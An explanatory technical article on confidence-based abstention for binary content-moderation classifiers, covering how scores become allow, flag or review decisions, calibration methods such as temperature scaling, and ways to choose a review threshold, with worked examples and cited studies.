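# Confidence-based abstention for a binary classifier with human review

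## What the rule does and why it serves as a baseline

Confidence-based abstention divides work between a binary classifier and a human reviewer. A binary classifier is a program that sorts inputs into two classes, such as harmful and acceptable posts on a social platform, and it usually produces a probability for each class. If either probability is high enough, the classifier's answer stands. Otherwise, the input goes to the reviewer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the examples of a program that passes a tumour diagnosis to a radiologist and one that defers a borderline loan application to an analyst. The practice is also called selective prediction or classification with a reject option.

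### From score to action

A moderation system of this kind can allow a post, flag it as harmful or hold it for review. Take the sentence "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group", which Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, use as an example of an acceptable post. The classifier turns the sentence into a score, written p, which is the probability it assigns to the post being harmful. The probability of "acceptable" is then 1 − p. The confidence is the larger of the two:

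c = max(p, 1 − p)

It lies between 0.5, where the classifier favours neither class, and 1. The confidence rule compares c with a single threshold t:

- if c < t, the post goes to review;
- if c ≥ t and p is below 0.5, the system allows the post;
- if c ≥ t and p is above 0.5, the system flags it.

Suppose the threshold t is 0.965, the value Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues arrived at for their own classifier. If the sentence about Pacific Islanders gets a score of 0.02, the confidence is 0.98, which is above the threshold, so the system allows it. If the mention of a racial group raises the score to 0.30, the classifier still correctly labels the sentence acceptable, but its confidence falls to 0.70, so a reviewer has to look. If the score is 0.97, the confidence is also 0.97, and the system flags the harmless sentence without human review. The rule can't prevent that mistake because it uses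 only the classifier's confidence, which can be high even when the classifier is wrong.

The procedure is single-view, meaning it runs one model once on one version of the post. Setting t to 0.5 turns review off, and raising t towards 1 sends more posts to human reviewers.

### Counting what happens

Five measures describe how such a system behaves. The counts below come from an invented batch of 1,000 posts, 200 of them harmful.

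| | Allowed | Reviewed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 10 | 50 | 140 | 200 |
| Acceptable posts | 656 | 120 | 24 | 800 |
| All posts | 666 | 170 | 164 | 1,000 |

| Measure | How to compute it | In this batch |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | reviewed posts ÷ all posts | 170 / 1,000 = 17% |
| Coverage | automatic decisions ÷ all posts | 830 / 1,000 = 83% |
| False-allow rate | harmful posts allowed ÷ all harmful posts | 10 / 200 = 5% |
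| False-flag rate | acceptable posts flagged ÷ all acceptable posts | 24 / 800 = 3% |
| Selective risk | wrong automatic decisions ÷ all automatic decisions | 34 / 830 = 4.1% |

An error rate means very little without the review rate. The false-allow rate divides by all harmful posts, including the 50 that went to reviewers, so moving five of the ten wrongly allowed posts into the review queue would halve the rate to 2.5% without improving the classifier. A system that sends every post to review has a false-allow rate and a false-flag rate of zero, as happened with HateBERT, one of the alternative classifiers that Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tried.

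Selective risk has a different weakness because it combines missed hate speech and wrongful flags into one error rate. If all 34 wrong decisions in the batch had been harmful posts allowed through, selective risk would still be 4.1%, but the false-allow rate would be 17%. A platform that is more concerned about missed hate speech than wrongful flags also needs the separate error rate for each class.

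### Where the rule comes from

The reject option goes back at least to Chow (1957), who treated character recognition by machine as a statistical decision problem with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow (1970) worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate trade off against each other. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives the two-class rule in essentially its present form, rejecting an input if the larger of p and 1 − p falls below a threshold of at least one half. Hellman and Raviv credited Chow with showing that this rule is optimal, with a threshold that depends on the relative weights of an error and a rejection.

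It is easy to see why it should be optimal. If p is the true probability that a post is harmful, then 1 − c is the probability that the automatic decision on that post is wrong. Sending the least confident posts to review means sending those most likely to go wrong, and no other selection of the same size would remove more expected errors. Hellman and Raviv also derived a ceiling on the amount of review. Every rejected input has an error probability above 1 − t, so the rejected inputs alone would have contributed at least (1 − t) times the review rate to the errors of a system with no review. Turned round, this gives

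review rate ≤ (error rate with no review) / (1 − t)

For a classifier that errs on 5% of inputs and a threshold of 0.9, at most half of the inputs go to review. This limit and the rule's optimality both assume that p is the true probability. A trained classifier only estimates that probability, and if the estimate is poor, neither is guaranteed.

The term selective classification comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, who described such a system as a pair of functions. One function, f, predicts the label. The other, g, decides whether to use the prediction, and for the confidence rule g(x) is 1 when c(x) ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the average value of g. Selective risk is the average loss over the accepted inputs, or E[loss × g] / E[g], which reduces to the 34 out of 830 above when each mistake has a loss of 1. *Optimal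 strategies for reject option classifiers*, a paper of 2021, describes *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021)

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes selective risk and coverage as antagonistic, because lowering the risk generally means accepting lower coverage.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also found a setting in which thresholding a classifier's own output is not the best policy. They assumed that some classifier in the family makes no errors, and they required zero risk with certainty. The best strategy is then to act only where all the classifiers in the family that fit the training data perfectly agree. Hate speech labels are too disputed for the no-error assumption to hold, but the result shows that whether Chow's rule is optimal depends on knowing the true probabilities.

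Neural network classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the rule to the largest of these numbers and called it "softmax response". Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, mislabeled about 6.5% of validation images when it had to label them all. On a held-out half of those images, a threshold that kept 79% of them reduced the error among those kept to 0.9%.

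Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the same quantity, the maximum softmax probability, as a baseline for detecting errors. In one test, a classifier sorted film reviews into positive and negative and got 11.9% of them wrong. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The wrong answers had an average confidence of 74%, which Hendrycks and Gimpel took as a sign that confidence is misleading when read on its own. That evidence is weak for two classes, because confidence cannot fall below 50% and even a classifier with accurate probabilities makes some mistakes at 74%. The 82% is more useful because it shows that confidence helps rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, though a review queue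 could use a much better ranking.

### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a simple method that a more elaborate one has to beat. The confidence rule works well as a baseline because a platform with a classifier already has a confidence for every post and needs only some labelled examples to set one threshold. Any further signal adds expense. The disagreement rule, for instance, runs the pipeline on two versions of a post and sends the post to review if the two actions differ, so someone has to produce the second version and pay for the second run. That expense is justified only if the disagreement rule catches more errors than the confidence rule at the same review rate.

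Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax response with Monte Carlo dropout, which takes more computation because it runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and treats variation in the output as uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout did almost exactly as well as softmax response on two collections of small images, but worse on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. When each method was used to classify 60% of the ImageNet images, the error was 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout.

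More elaborate methods sometimes outperform confidence-based abstention. In *Boosting with Abstention* (2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri called confidence-based abstention the standard approach, but instead trained a separate rejection function alongside the classifier. Their experiments suggested a significant improvement over two confidence-based algorithms. They also gave a simple example of how this can happen. A linear classifier splits a line at one point, and its confidence grows with distance from that point, so a confidence threshold can only reject a band around the split. If the inputs worth rejecting lie at one end of the line, no threshold can reject them without also rejecting the inputs closer to the split.

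### The reference study

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues compare the confidence rule with the disagreement rule and a two-threshold rule in hate-speech moderation. The two-threshold rule allows posts that score below a lower cut-off, flags those that score above an upper cut-off and sends the rest to human review. Their main classifier is multilingual BERT, a language model pre-trained on text in many languages, which they trained further on English examples labelled hateful or not.

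The English examples come from HateBenchSet, which has 7,838 manually labelled samples covering 34 identity groups. The title of the paper that introduced the set suggests that large language models wrote the samples, so even the English "posts" are probably not what users typed. Each test example in the study appears in the original English, in code-mixed Tamil-English and in Tamil. Code-mixed text combines languages within a sentence, often with Tamil words in Latin letters. The sentence about Pacific Islanders became "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous", where "oru" is Tamil for "a".

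A machine generated the code-mixed versions, and each kept the label of its English original. The team read 500 randomly chosen pairs and filtered out about 1,000 rows, roughly a quarter of the initial set, because the text was poor or the label no longer fit. That left 3,017 test examples in each version. Some changes in meaning probably remain. For example, one hateful sample calls people with mental health problems "a great source of entertainment", but its code-mixed version means something closer to "people with mental health issues will be fun", which is milder and odder. The team acknowledges that filtering may also have removed the messiest examples, and they describe the data as a controlled stress test rather than an estimate of real code-mixed traffic.

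The strength of the design is that all three test versions carry the same underlying content, so a change in the system's action cannot come from different topics or targets, though it can come from a faulty rewrite. The team tuned the thresholds on 738 clean English development examples and kept them fixed for all three versions, much as a platform might set up its system on English and later meet users who write differently. The study did not test how well each rule would do if tuned on Tamil-English examples.

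## Computing the confidence score and deciding whether to calibrate it

The confidence rule needs a score p for every post. The formula for p depends on how the classifier produces its answer, and a wrong formula can fill the review queue with the wrong posts without causing a visible error.

### Scores from a trained classifier

Many binary classifiers end in a single raw number z, known as a logit, which can take any value. A sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

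p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Positive logits point to "harmful" and negative ones to "acceptable". Other classifiers end in two logits, z_h for harmful and z_a for acceptable, and pass both through a softmax:

p = e^(z_h) / (e^(z_h) + e^(z_a))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(z_h) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_h − z_a))), which is the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. The two designs are therefore equivalent, with z = z_h − z_a. In both, the confidence is c = 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|)), which depends only on how far z is from zero.

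The most common mistake is to use p itself as the confidence. A post with a p of 0.02 is confidently classified as acceptable, but a program that reviews everything with p below 0.965 would send it to a person, along with nearly every other acceptable post. Applying a softmax to a single logit is worse, because the result is always 1 and nothing goes to review. Some libraries apply a separate sigmoid to each of two outputs, which suits tasks where a post can belong to both classes. The two results need not add up to 1, so neither can serve as p without further work.

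Storing probabilities in 16 bits can also cause trouble, because every value above about 0.9998 rounds to exactly 1 and all posts with a logit above about 8.3 tie. This hardly matters at a threshold of 0.965, but an overconfident model may need a threshold much closer to 1. Storing the logits instead avoids the problem.

### Scores from a language model

A platform can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a post is harmful. Language models generate text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and they assign a probability to every possible next token. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for moderation models, gave each model a choice between option A, flag, and option B, do not flag. The score is the probability of the token "A" as a share of the two:

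p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

This is again a two-way softmax, and it needs only one run. After the division, the score doesn't show how likely the two labels were overall. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.02 and "B" 0.01, the formula returns 0.67, although the model put 97% of its probability on other tokens. Checking the sum of the two probabilities before dividing is a simple safeguard. Hu began the answer with fixed text, so that one of the labels was the natural next token, and read the probabilities at that point.

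The score also reflects the model's preference between label tokens, which has nothing to do with the post. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in tests of four models on three benchmarks. In four of the twelve combinations, the model went from mostly missing harmful items to mostly flagging acceptable ones, or the reverse. On a set of moral judgements, OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, missed 80% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable ones before the swap, and missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73% after it. Averaging the scores from both letter assignments might cancel some of this effect, but it requires a second run.

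*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness in guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. One of them, Llama-Guard, put the probability of "safe" at 75.5% when the input was a single space, and at 18.2% when it was only the word "unsafe", which is harmless on its own.

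Some providers hide token probabilities, as OpenAI does for gpt-5.4-mini, one of the models in Hu's comparison. One alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence. Hu asked for a number from 1 to 10, so a threshold of 0.965 can only separate the tens from lower scores. The stated number also may not match the model's token probabilities.

Another option is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and use the share of "flag" votes as p. Five votes allow only three levels of confidence, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets full confidence. This method also loses the main practical advantage of a single-view rule, because it takes five runs.

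Hu compared the three methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower value means confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, the area was 0.096 with label-token probabilities, 0.102 with stated confidence and 0.190 with five votes. Label-token probabilities did best for all six general-purpose models in the comparison. Stated confidence is a reasonable substitute if the probabilities are hidden. Repeated votes take the most computation and usually did worst.

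### Margin, entropy and variance produce the same queue

Software for uncertainty estimation often offers several measures besides confidence. With two classes they all put posts in the same order. Take a post with confidence c, so that its two class probabilities are c and 1 − c, and let c rise from 0.5 to 1:

- The margin is the difference between the two probabilities, c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, which rises with c.
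- The variance is p(1 − p) = c(1 − c). Its derivative is 1 − 2c, which is negative above 0.5, so variance falls as c rises.
- The entropy is H = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c). Its derivative is ln((1 − c) / c), which is also negative above 0.5, so entropy falls as c rises.

A post with higher confidence than another therefore also has a larger margin, lower entropy and lower variance. Every confidence threshold has an equivalent threshold on each of the other measures that sends exactly the same posts to review. The table gives the equivalents of the 0.965 confidence threshold from the study by Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues.

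| Measure | Equivalent threshold | A post goes to review if its value is |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, c | 0.965 | lower |
| Margin, 2c − 1 | 0.93 | lower |
| Distance of the logit from zero, ln(c / (1 − c)) | 3.32 | lower |
| Entropy, H | 0.152 nats | higher |
| Variance, c(1 − c) | 0.034 | higher |

Entropy is in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Some software uses base-2 logarithms and reports bits, which makes the equivalent threshold 0.219. A team that applied the 0.152-nat cut-off to entropy in bits would effectively raise its confidence threshold from 0.965 to about 0.978 and send more posts to review.

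The equivalence does not hold with three or more classes. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a higher maximum than 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, but a smaller margin between the top two classes (0 versus 0.175). Research on image classifiers with many classes can therefore find differences between these measures that do not apply to a binary classifier. Hu left entropy out of the comparison of confidence signals for this reason.

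A study of medical literature screening shows that a simple threshold can be easy to miss inside a complicated method. People who write a systematic review first have to decide which of several thousand papers are relevant. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, trained a classifier that combines each paper's text with a graph linking it to similar papers. Two tests marked a paper as "maybe". The first did so if the probabilities of "include" and "exclude" differed by less than 0.15. The second did so if the paper's text-based and graph-based representations had a cosine similarity below zero, on a scale from −1 to 1.

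Rahgozar and Mortezaagha ran both tests on 6,932 papers from eight drug reviews. They trained with three random seeds, which gave 20,796 results. The representation test never flagged a result, because the lowest similarity was 0.05 and the median was 0.91. The combined method flagged 14.5% of the results. A single line of code that checked for a probability gap below 0.15 flagged exactly the same ones, and this check is equivalent to the confidence rule with a threshold of 0.575.

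Rahgozar and Mortezaagha also tried entropy with a cut-off of about 0.624 nats. It marked 42.2% of the results and caught 53.1% of the relevant papers, compared with 21.1% for the probability gap. It caught more because its threshold was looser. An entropy of 0.624 nats corresponds to a probability gap of about 0.37, so the two tests are otherwise the same. They describe the two as different points on one curve.

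The match between the probability gap and entropy is a mathematical identity, but the match with the full two-part method is specific to these papers and settings. Similarity between representations is not a function of p, so a higher similarity cut-off would have marked papers that no confidence threshold can single out. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha suggest setting that cut-off at a percentile of the training data, which they left for later work. They call the first test a "logit gap", although it compares probabilities. Using a true logit gap of 0.15 would set the confidence threshold at only 0.537.

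### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should correctly label 90% of the posts to which it assigns a confidence of 0.9. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping posts by confidence and averaging the absolute difference between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If 40% of posts fall in a group with an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.87, that group adds 0.04 to the error.

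A classifier can be well calibrated and still be bad at choosing which posts to review. In a batch of 1,000 posts with 200 harmful ones, a classifier that gives every post a score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the posts are harmful. But every post then has a confidence of 0.8, so a threshold sends either all of them to review or none. A classifier whose confidence is always much too high can still work well with a threshold, provided its wrong answers get lower confidence than its right ones.

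Temperature scaling is the most common way to calibrate a trained model. It divides every logit by one positive number T, chosen to fit labelled examples that the model has not trained on. A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of posts by confidence, because a logit that lies further from zero than another still does after both are divided by T. The predicted labels also stay the same, because no logit changes sign.

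Temperature scaling changes the threshold that produces a given review queue. A confidence of 0.965 has a logit of 3.32. A temperature of 2 reduces the logit to 1.66 and the confidence to 0.840, so a threshold of 0.840 on the scaled confidence selects the same posts that 0.965 selected before. A team that applied the temperature but kept the threshold at 0.965 would review every post with an original confidence below 0.9987.

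*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a three-class example in which changing the temperature reorders inputs by confidence. At a temperature of 1, one input has a confidence of 0.576 and another 0.512. At a temperature of 3, the first drops to 0.411 and the second only to 0.428. The order can change because confidence with more than two classes depends on the logits of all the losing classes, and temperature affects them unevenly. Rabanser and Papernot note that earlier studies disagreed about whether calibration helps or harms abstention. With two classes, temperature scaling does neither at a given review rate, because the review queue stays the same.

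Methods that add a constant to the logit, however, can change the order in which posts go to review. Platt scaling, for instance, replaces z with az + b. Suppose one post has a logit of 2 and another has a logit of −2.5. Their confidences are 0.88 for "harmful" and 0.92 for "acceptable", so the first post goes to review sooner. Adding 1 changes the logits to 3 and −1.5 and the confidences to 0.95 and 0.82, so the second post now goes first. The order of the scores p stays the same, but the first logit has moved away from 0, where confidence is lowest, and the second has moved toward it. A post with a logit of −0.5 would also switch from "acceptable" to "harmful".

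After that shift, a confidence threshold of 0.965 sends a post to human review if its original score is between about 0.013 and 0.910, a band that no longer centres on 0.5. This may be an improvement if the classifier is biased towards "acceptable", because its confident "acceptable" labels are then less reliable than its confident "harmful" ones. Without this bias, the shift makes the review queue worse.

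Methods that sort scores into a few bins and replace each score with its bin's average also give all posts in a bin the same confidence, so the choice of which ones to send to human review is effectively random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using these methods for abstention.

They also measured how much calibration contributes. Their benchmark is a perfect ordering, in which a system accepts all its correct answers before any wrong ones. A classifier with 90% accuracy would then make no errors until coverage passed 90%. The selective-classification gap is the difference between the accuracy under this ordering and the system's actual accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes: labels that nobody could predict from the input, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and distribution shift.

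They trained three kinds of image classifier and compared plain confidence with temperature scaling and two methods that can reorder inputs: self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of uncertain examples during training, and an ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks. Rabanser gives these results for a small network on StanfordCars, a set of car photographs in 196 classes. The gap is averaged over all coverage levels.

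| Method | Calibration error | Gap to perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.110 | 0.176 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.025 | 0.177 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.058 | 0.166 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.025 | 0.159 |

Temperature scaling removed more than three quarters of the calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. The ensemble had the same calibration error as temperature scaling but a smaller gap, and self-adaptive training had a smaller gap despite being less well calibrated. The gains were modest, though. The ensemble of five networks reduced the gap by about a tenth, and part of that reduction may come from better predictions rather than better ranking, because an ensemble changes both.

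Better ranking can't close the whole gap either. Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on multiple-choice exam questions and found an average gap of 0.107. The gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter with the least agreement about the answer. Hate speech labels are often disputed, so some errors would remain after review whichever score was used.

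A platform that tunes its threshold on labelled posts can skip temperature scaling, because tuning produces the same review queue with or without it. The platform does need calibrated probabilities if it derives the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews. They also help if reviewers see the probability, or if the threshold must keep its meaning when a new model replaces the old one. Adding a constant can change which posts reviewers see, so it needs a separate test that compares results with and without it at the same review rate.

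### How well calibrated moderation models are

The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks, some with prompts that users send to a chatbot and some with the chatbot's responses. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Llama-Guard's average error on prompts was 28.5%. Several models made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified.

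A classifier can perform well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful prompts a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

Temperature scaling helped little, probably because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one benchmark and used it on all the others. Llama-Guard's error fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on the benchmark used to fit its temperature, but only from 28.6% to 26.0% on another set of prompts. MD-Judge's average error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

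They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. It divides each class probability by the probability the model gives that class for an empty input, here a single space. This adds a constant to the logit. The average error on prompts fell for five of the six models tested on them, mostly by small amounts, but WildGuard's rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard rates a single space as 99.5% safe, so the method shifts every logit about 5.3 towards "unsafe", which is more than the 3.32 between a confidence of 0.5 and one of 0.965. Contextual calibration can therefore change the review queue drastically, and a lower calibration error would not show whether the new queue was better.

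Hu provides more recent evidence, from September 2026. The benchmark combines about 200 items from each of seven existing safety datasets, and Hu tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on it. For each general-purpose model, Hu fitted a temperature on half the items and measured calibration on the other half, repeating this over 20 random splits. The last two columns of the table show the share of automatic decisions that were wrong with no review and with the least confident half of the items sent to review.

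| Model | Calibration error | Best temperature | Calibration error after scaling | Errors, no review | Errors, half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 5.9 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.169 | 6.2 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 8.1 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.198 | 5.7 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.125 | 2.7 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
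| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

All six models were overconfident. For Llama-3.1-8B, a temperature of 9 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.62. Scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This is much better than Liu and colleagues' result, though Hu fitted and tested each temperature on items from the same pool. The last two columns are the same before and after scaling because scaling does not change the order of the items.

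Choosing a model by its calibration error can mean choosing the one that gains less from human review. Before scaling, OLMo-2-7B had a lower calibration error than Mistral-7B, but reviewing half of the items cut its error rate by only about a quarter, compared with more than half for Mistral-7B. Similarly, stated confidence was better calibrated than label-token probabilities for all six models, but worse at ranking errors.

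A single temperature cannot correct Llama-3.1-8B's overuse of the "flag" label, because it lowers the model's confidence in both labels alike. The model wrongly flagged 85% of the acceptable items, and its calibration error was 0.73 on acceptable items but only 0.03 on harmful ones. An added constant could treat the two labels differently, but Hu tested only temperatures.

The four guard models were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models. Excluding benchmarks that overlapped with the guard models' training data, their mean calibration error was 0.13, compared with 0.205. However, one guard model, ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items.

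These figures describe fairly small, older models, so they are a poor guide to the calibration of the newest commercial ones. Among the commercial models Hu tested, gpt-4.1-mini had a calibration error of 0.146, and gpt-5.4-mini has no recorded error because its token probabilities are hidden. The share of harmful items in the test set matters even more. About half of Hu's items are harmful, while on most platforms harmful posts are a small minority. If only 5% of posts were harmful and Llama-3.1-8B kept the same error rates for each class, it would label about 19% of posts correctly instead of 54%, but there is no reason to expect its confidence to fall accordingly. A platform that needs calibrated probabilities should therefore fit the calibration on a random sample of its own posts, so that the sample reflects how rare harmful posts are there.

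## Choosing the threshold

The threshold determines how many posts reviewers read and how many errors get past them. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) describes three ways to choose it. A platform can assign a cost to each error and each review and minimize the total, fix the number of reviews and minimize errors, or set a limit on errors and minimize reviews.

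*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that, when the probabilities are known, all three aims lead to the same kind of rule, which sends an input to review if its chance of error exceeds some cut-off. Posts therefore go to review in the same order whichever aim is chosen, and only the cut-off differs.

### By cost

Chow's rule comes from comparing the cost of a review with the expected cost of going without one. Let E be the cost of a wrong automatic decision and R the cost of a review. A post with confidence c has a probability 1 − c of getting the wrong label, so deciding it automatically costs (1 − c) × E on average. Review costs R, if the reviewer always gets it right. Review is cheaper when

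(1 − c) × E > R, or 1 − c > R / E

which makes the threshold t = 1 − R / E. (*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds the reviewer's own error rate to the comparison.)

If a review costs $0.50 and a mistake costs $10, the threshold is 0.95. A post with a confidence of 0.90 has an expected error cost of $1.00, so a review is worth paying for. At a confidence of 0.97, the expected cost is $0.30, so the automatic decision stands. If a review cost more than $5, half the cost of a mistake, it would not be worth paying for even at a confidence of 0.5. Pietraszek's analysis gives the same limit when both types of error cost the same, while unequal costs require separate thresholds for the two classes.

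The formula also gives the cost ratio that would justify a given threshold. The threshold of 0.965 in the study by Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues makes sense on cost grounds if a mistake costs about 29 times as much as a review.

The formula assumes calibrated confidence. If 15% of the posts with a confidence of 0.95 are mislabelled, each automatic decision on them costs $1.50 on average, three times the price of the review that the rule skips. A platform with labelled posts can avoid this problem by testing thresholds on them instead of using the formula. For each candidate threshold, it multiplies the number of wrong automatic decisions by E, adds the number of reviews times R, and picks the threshold with the lowest total.

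Labelled posts don't help with setting the costs, though. Pietraszek found in simulations that the cost assigned to abstaining strongly affected how many inputs the classifier left undecided, and concluded that the cost method suits fields where the costs are explicitly given. A lender can estimate the cost of a bad loan and of an hour of an analyst's time, but it is much harder to say how many minutes of a moderator's time equal the harm of one hateful post left online. Geifman and El-Yaniv raised the same difficulty with the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver.

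### By reviewer capacity

If 20,000 posts arrive each day and the reviewers can read 3,000, the review rate can't exceed 15%. To find the matching threshold, a platform collects the confidences of a recent sample of posts, sorts them and takes the value with 15% of the posts below it. This needs no labels, and miscalibration doesn't matter because the method uses only the order of the confidences.

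Ties can make a target review rate impossible to reach with a threshold alone. When a language model states its confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, many posts share each value. If 10% of posts have a confidence below 8 and another 20% have a confidence of exactly 8, no threshold gives a review rate of 15%, but reviewing every post below 8 and a random quarter of those at 8 does. The optimal rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* includes a random choice of this kind for inputs on the boundary.

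A platform also has to decide what counts as review. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), which concerns medical triage, counts urgent flags as well as deferred cases, because clinicians have to look at both. The same applies to a platform where a person confirms every flag. In the invented batch of 1,000 posts, with 170 deferred and 164 flagged, the staff would read 334 posts.

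This method fits a team whose size can't change in the short term, but it puts no limit on errors. If posts become harder to classify, the reviewers still read 3,000 a day and more mistakes get through. The platform will only notice this if it labels a sample of the automatic decisions.

### By error budget

The third method starts from the error rates a platform will accept. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues looked for the lowest review rate that kept the false-allow rate at or below 5% and the false-flag rate at or below 10%. They capped false allows more strictly because they regard letting hate speech through as the more serious error. Their threshold of 0.965 came from this search.

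With a single threshold t, the best choice is the smallest value that meets the caps on both the false-allow rate and the false-flag rate. Raising t can only move posts from automatic decision to review, and it doesn't change any predicted label. The number of harmful posts allowed therefore can't rise, and because the total number of harmful posts stays the same, neither can the false-allow rate. The same reasoning applies to the false-flag rate. The review rate can't fall. Once a threshold meets both caps, every higher threshold does too, with at least as much review. Some threshold always meets both caps, because one above every confidence sends all posts to review and brings both error rates to zero.

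The table below lists an invented development set of ten posts, five of them harmful, sorted by confidence. The last four columns in each row give the results of setting the threshold to that row's confidence, which sends every post above it in the table to review.

| Score p | Confidence c | Automatic action | True class | Review rate | False-allow rate | False-flag rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
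| 0.54 | 0.54 | flag | acceptable | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.41 | 0.59 | allow | harmful | 10% | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.34 | 0.66 | allow | acceptable | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | allow | harmful | 30% | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | flag | harmful | 40% | 0% | 20% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | allow | acceptable | 50% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | flag | acceptable | 60% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
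| 0.07 | 0.93 | allow | acceptable | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | flag | harmful | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | flag | harmful | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Caps of 5% and 10% would allow no errors in a set this small, so this example uses caps four times as large, 20% for false allows and 40% for false flags. The first two rows meet the false-flag cap but not the false-allow cap. The third row meets both, so the threshold is 0.66 and two of the ten posts go to review. Any threshold above 0.59 and up to 0.66 treats these ten posts identically, but the upper end is more cautious for new posts. As often happens with a single threshold, one cap, here the one for false allows, determined the choice, and the other error rate ended up lower than necessary.

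The same table works for the other two methods. If reviewers have time for 30% of posts, the threshold is 0.72. If a mistake counts as much as five reviews, Chow's formula gives a threshold of 0.80, which leads to five reviews and one mistake, equivalent to ten reviews. A threshold of 0.93 leads to seven reviews and no mistakes, because the acceptable post that the classifier would flag with a confidence of 0.88 goes to a reviewer instead. That difference is just luck in a set of ten posts, but in a set of several thousand it would suggest that the classifier is overconfident.

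Raising the threshold can increase or decrease selective risk, which is the fraction of automatic decisions that are wrong. Selective risk increases when a correct decision is sent to review, because the same number of errors is divided by fewer automatic decisions. In the table, selective risk falls to 17% at a threshold of 0.79 and rises to 25% at 0.88. A team with a selective-risk target of 20% could meet it at 0.79, then miss it by raising the threshold to 0.88 for safety.

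### How far to trust the development set

The smallest threshold that meets a cap tends to only just meet it. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues reported that their two-threshold rule had a false-allow rate of 4.78% on the development set, just under the 5% cap. They did not report how many of the 738 posts were harmful. If half were, the difference between 4.78% and 5% is 0.8 of a post.

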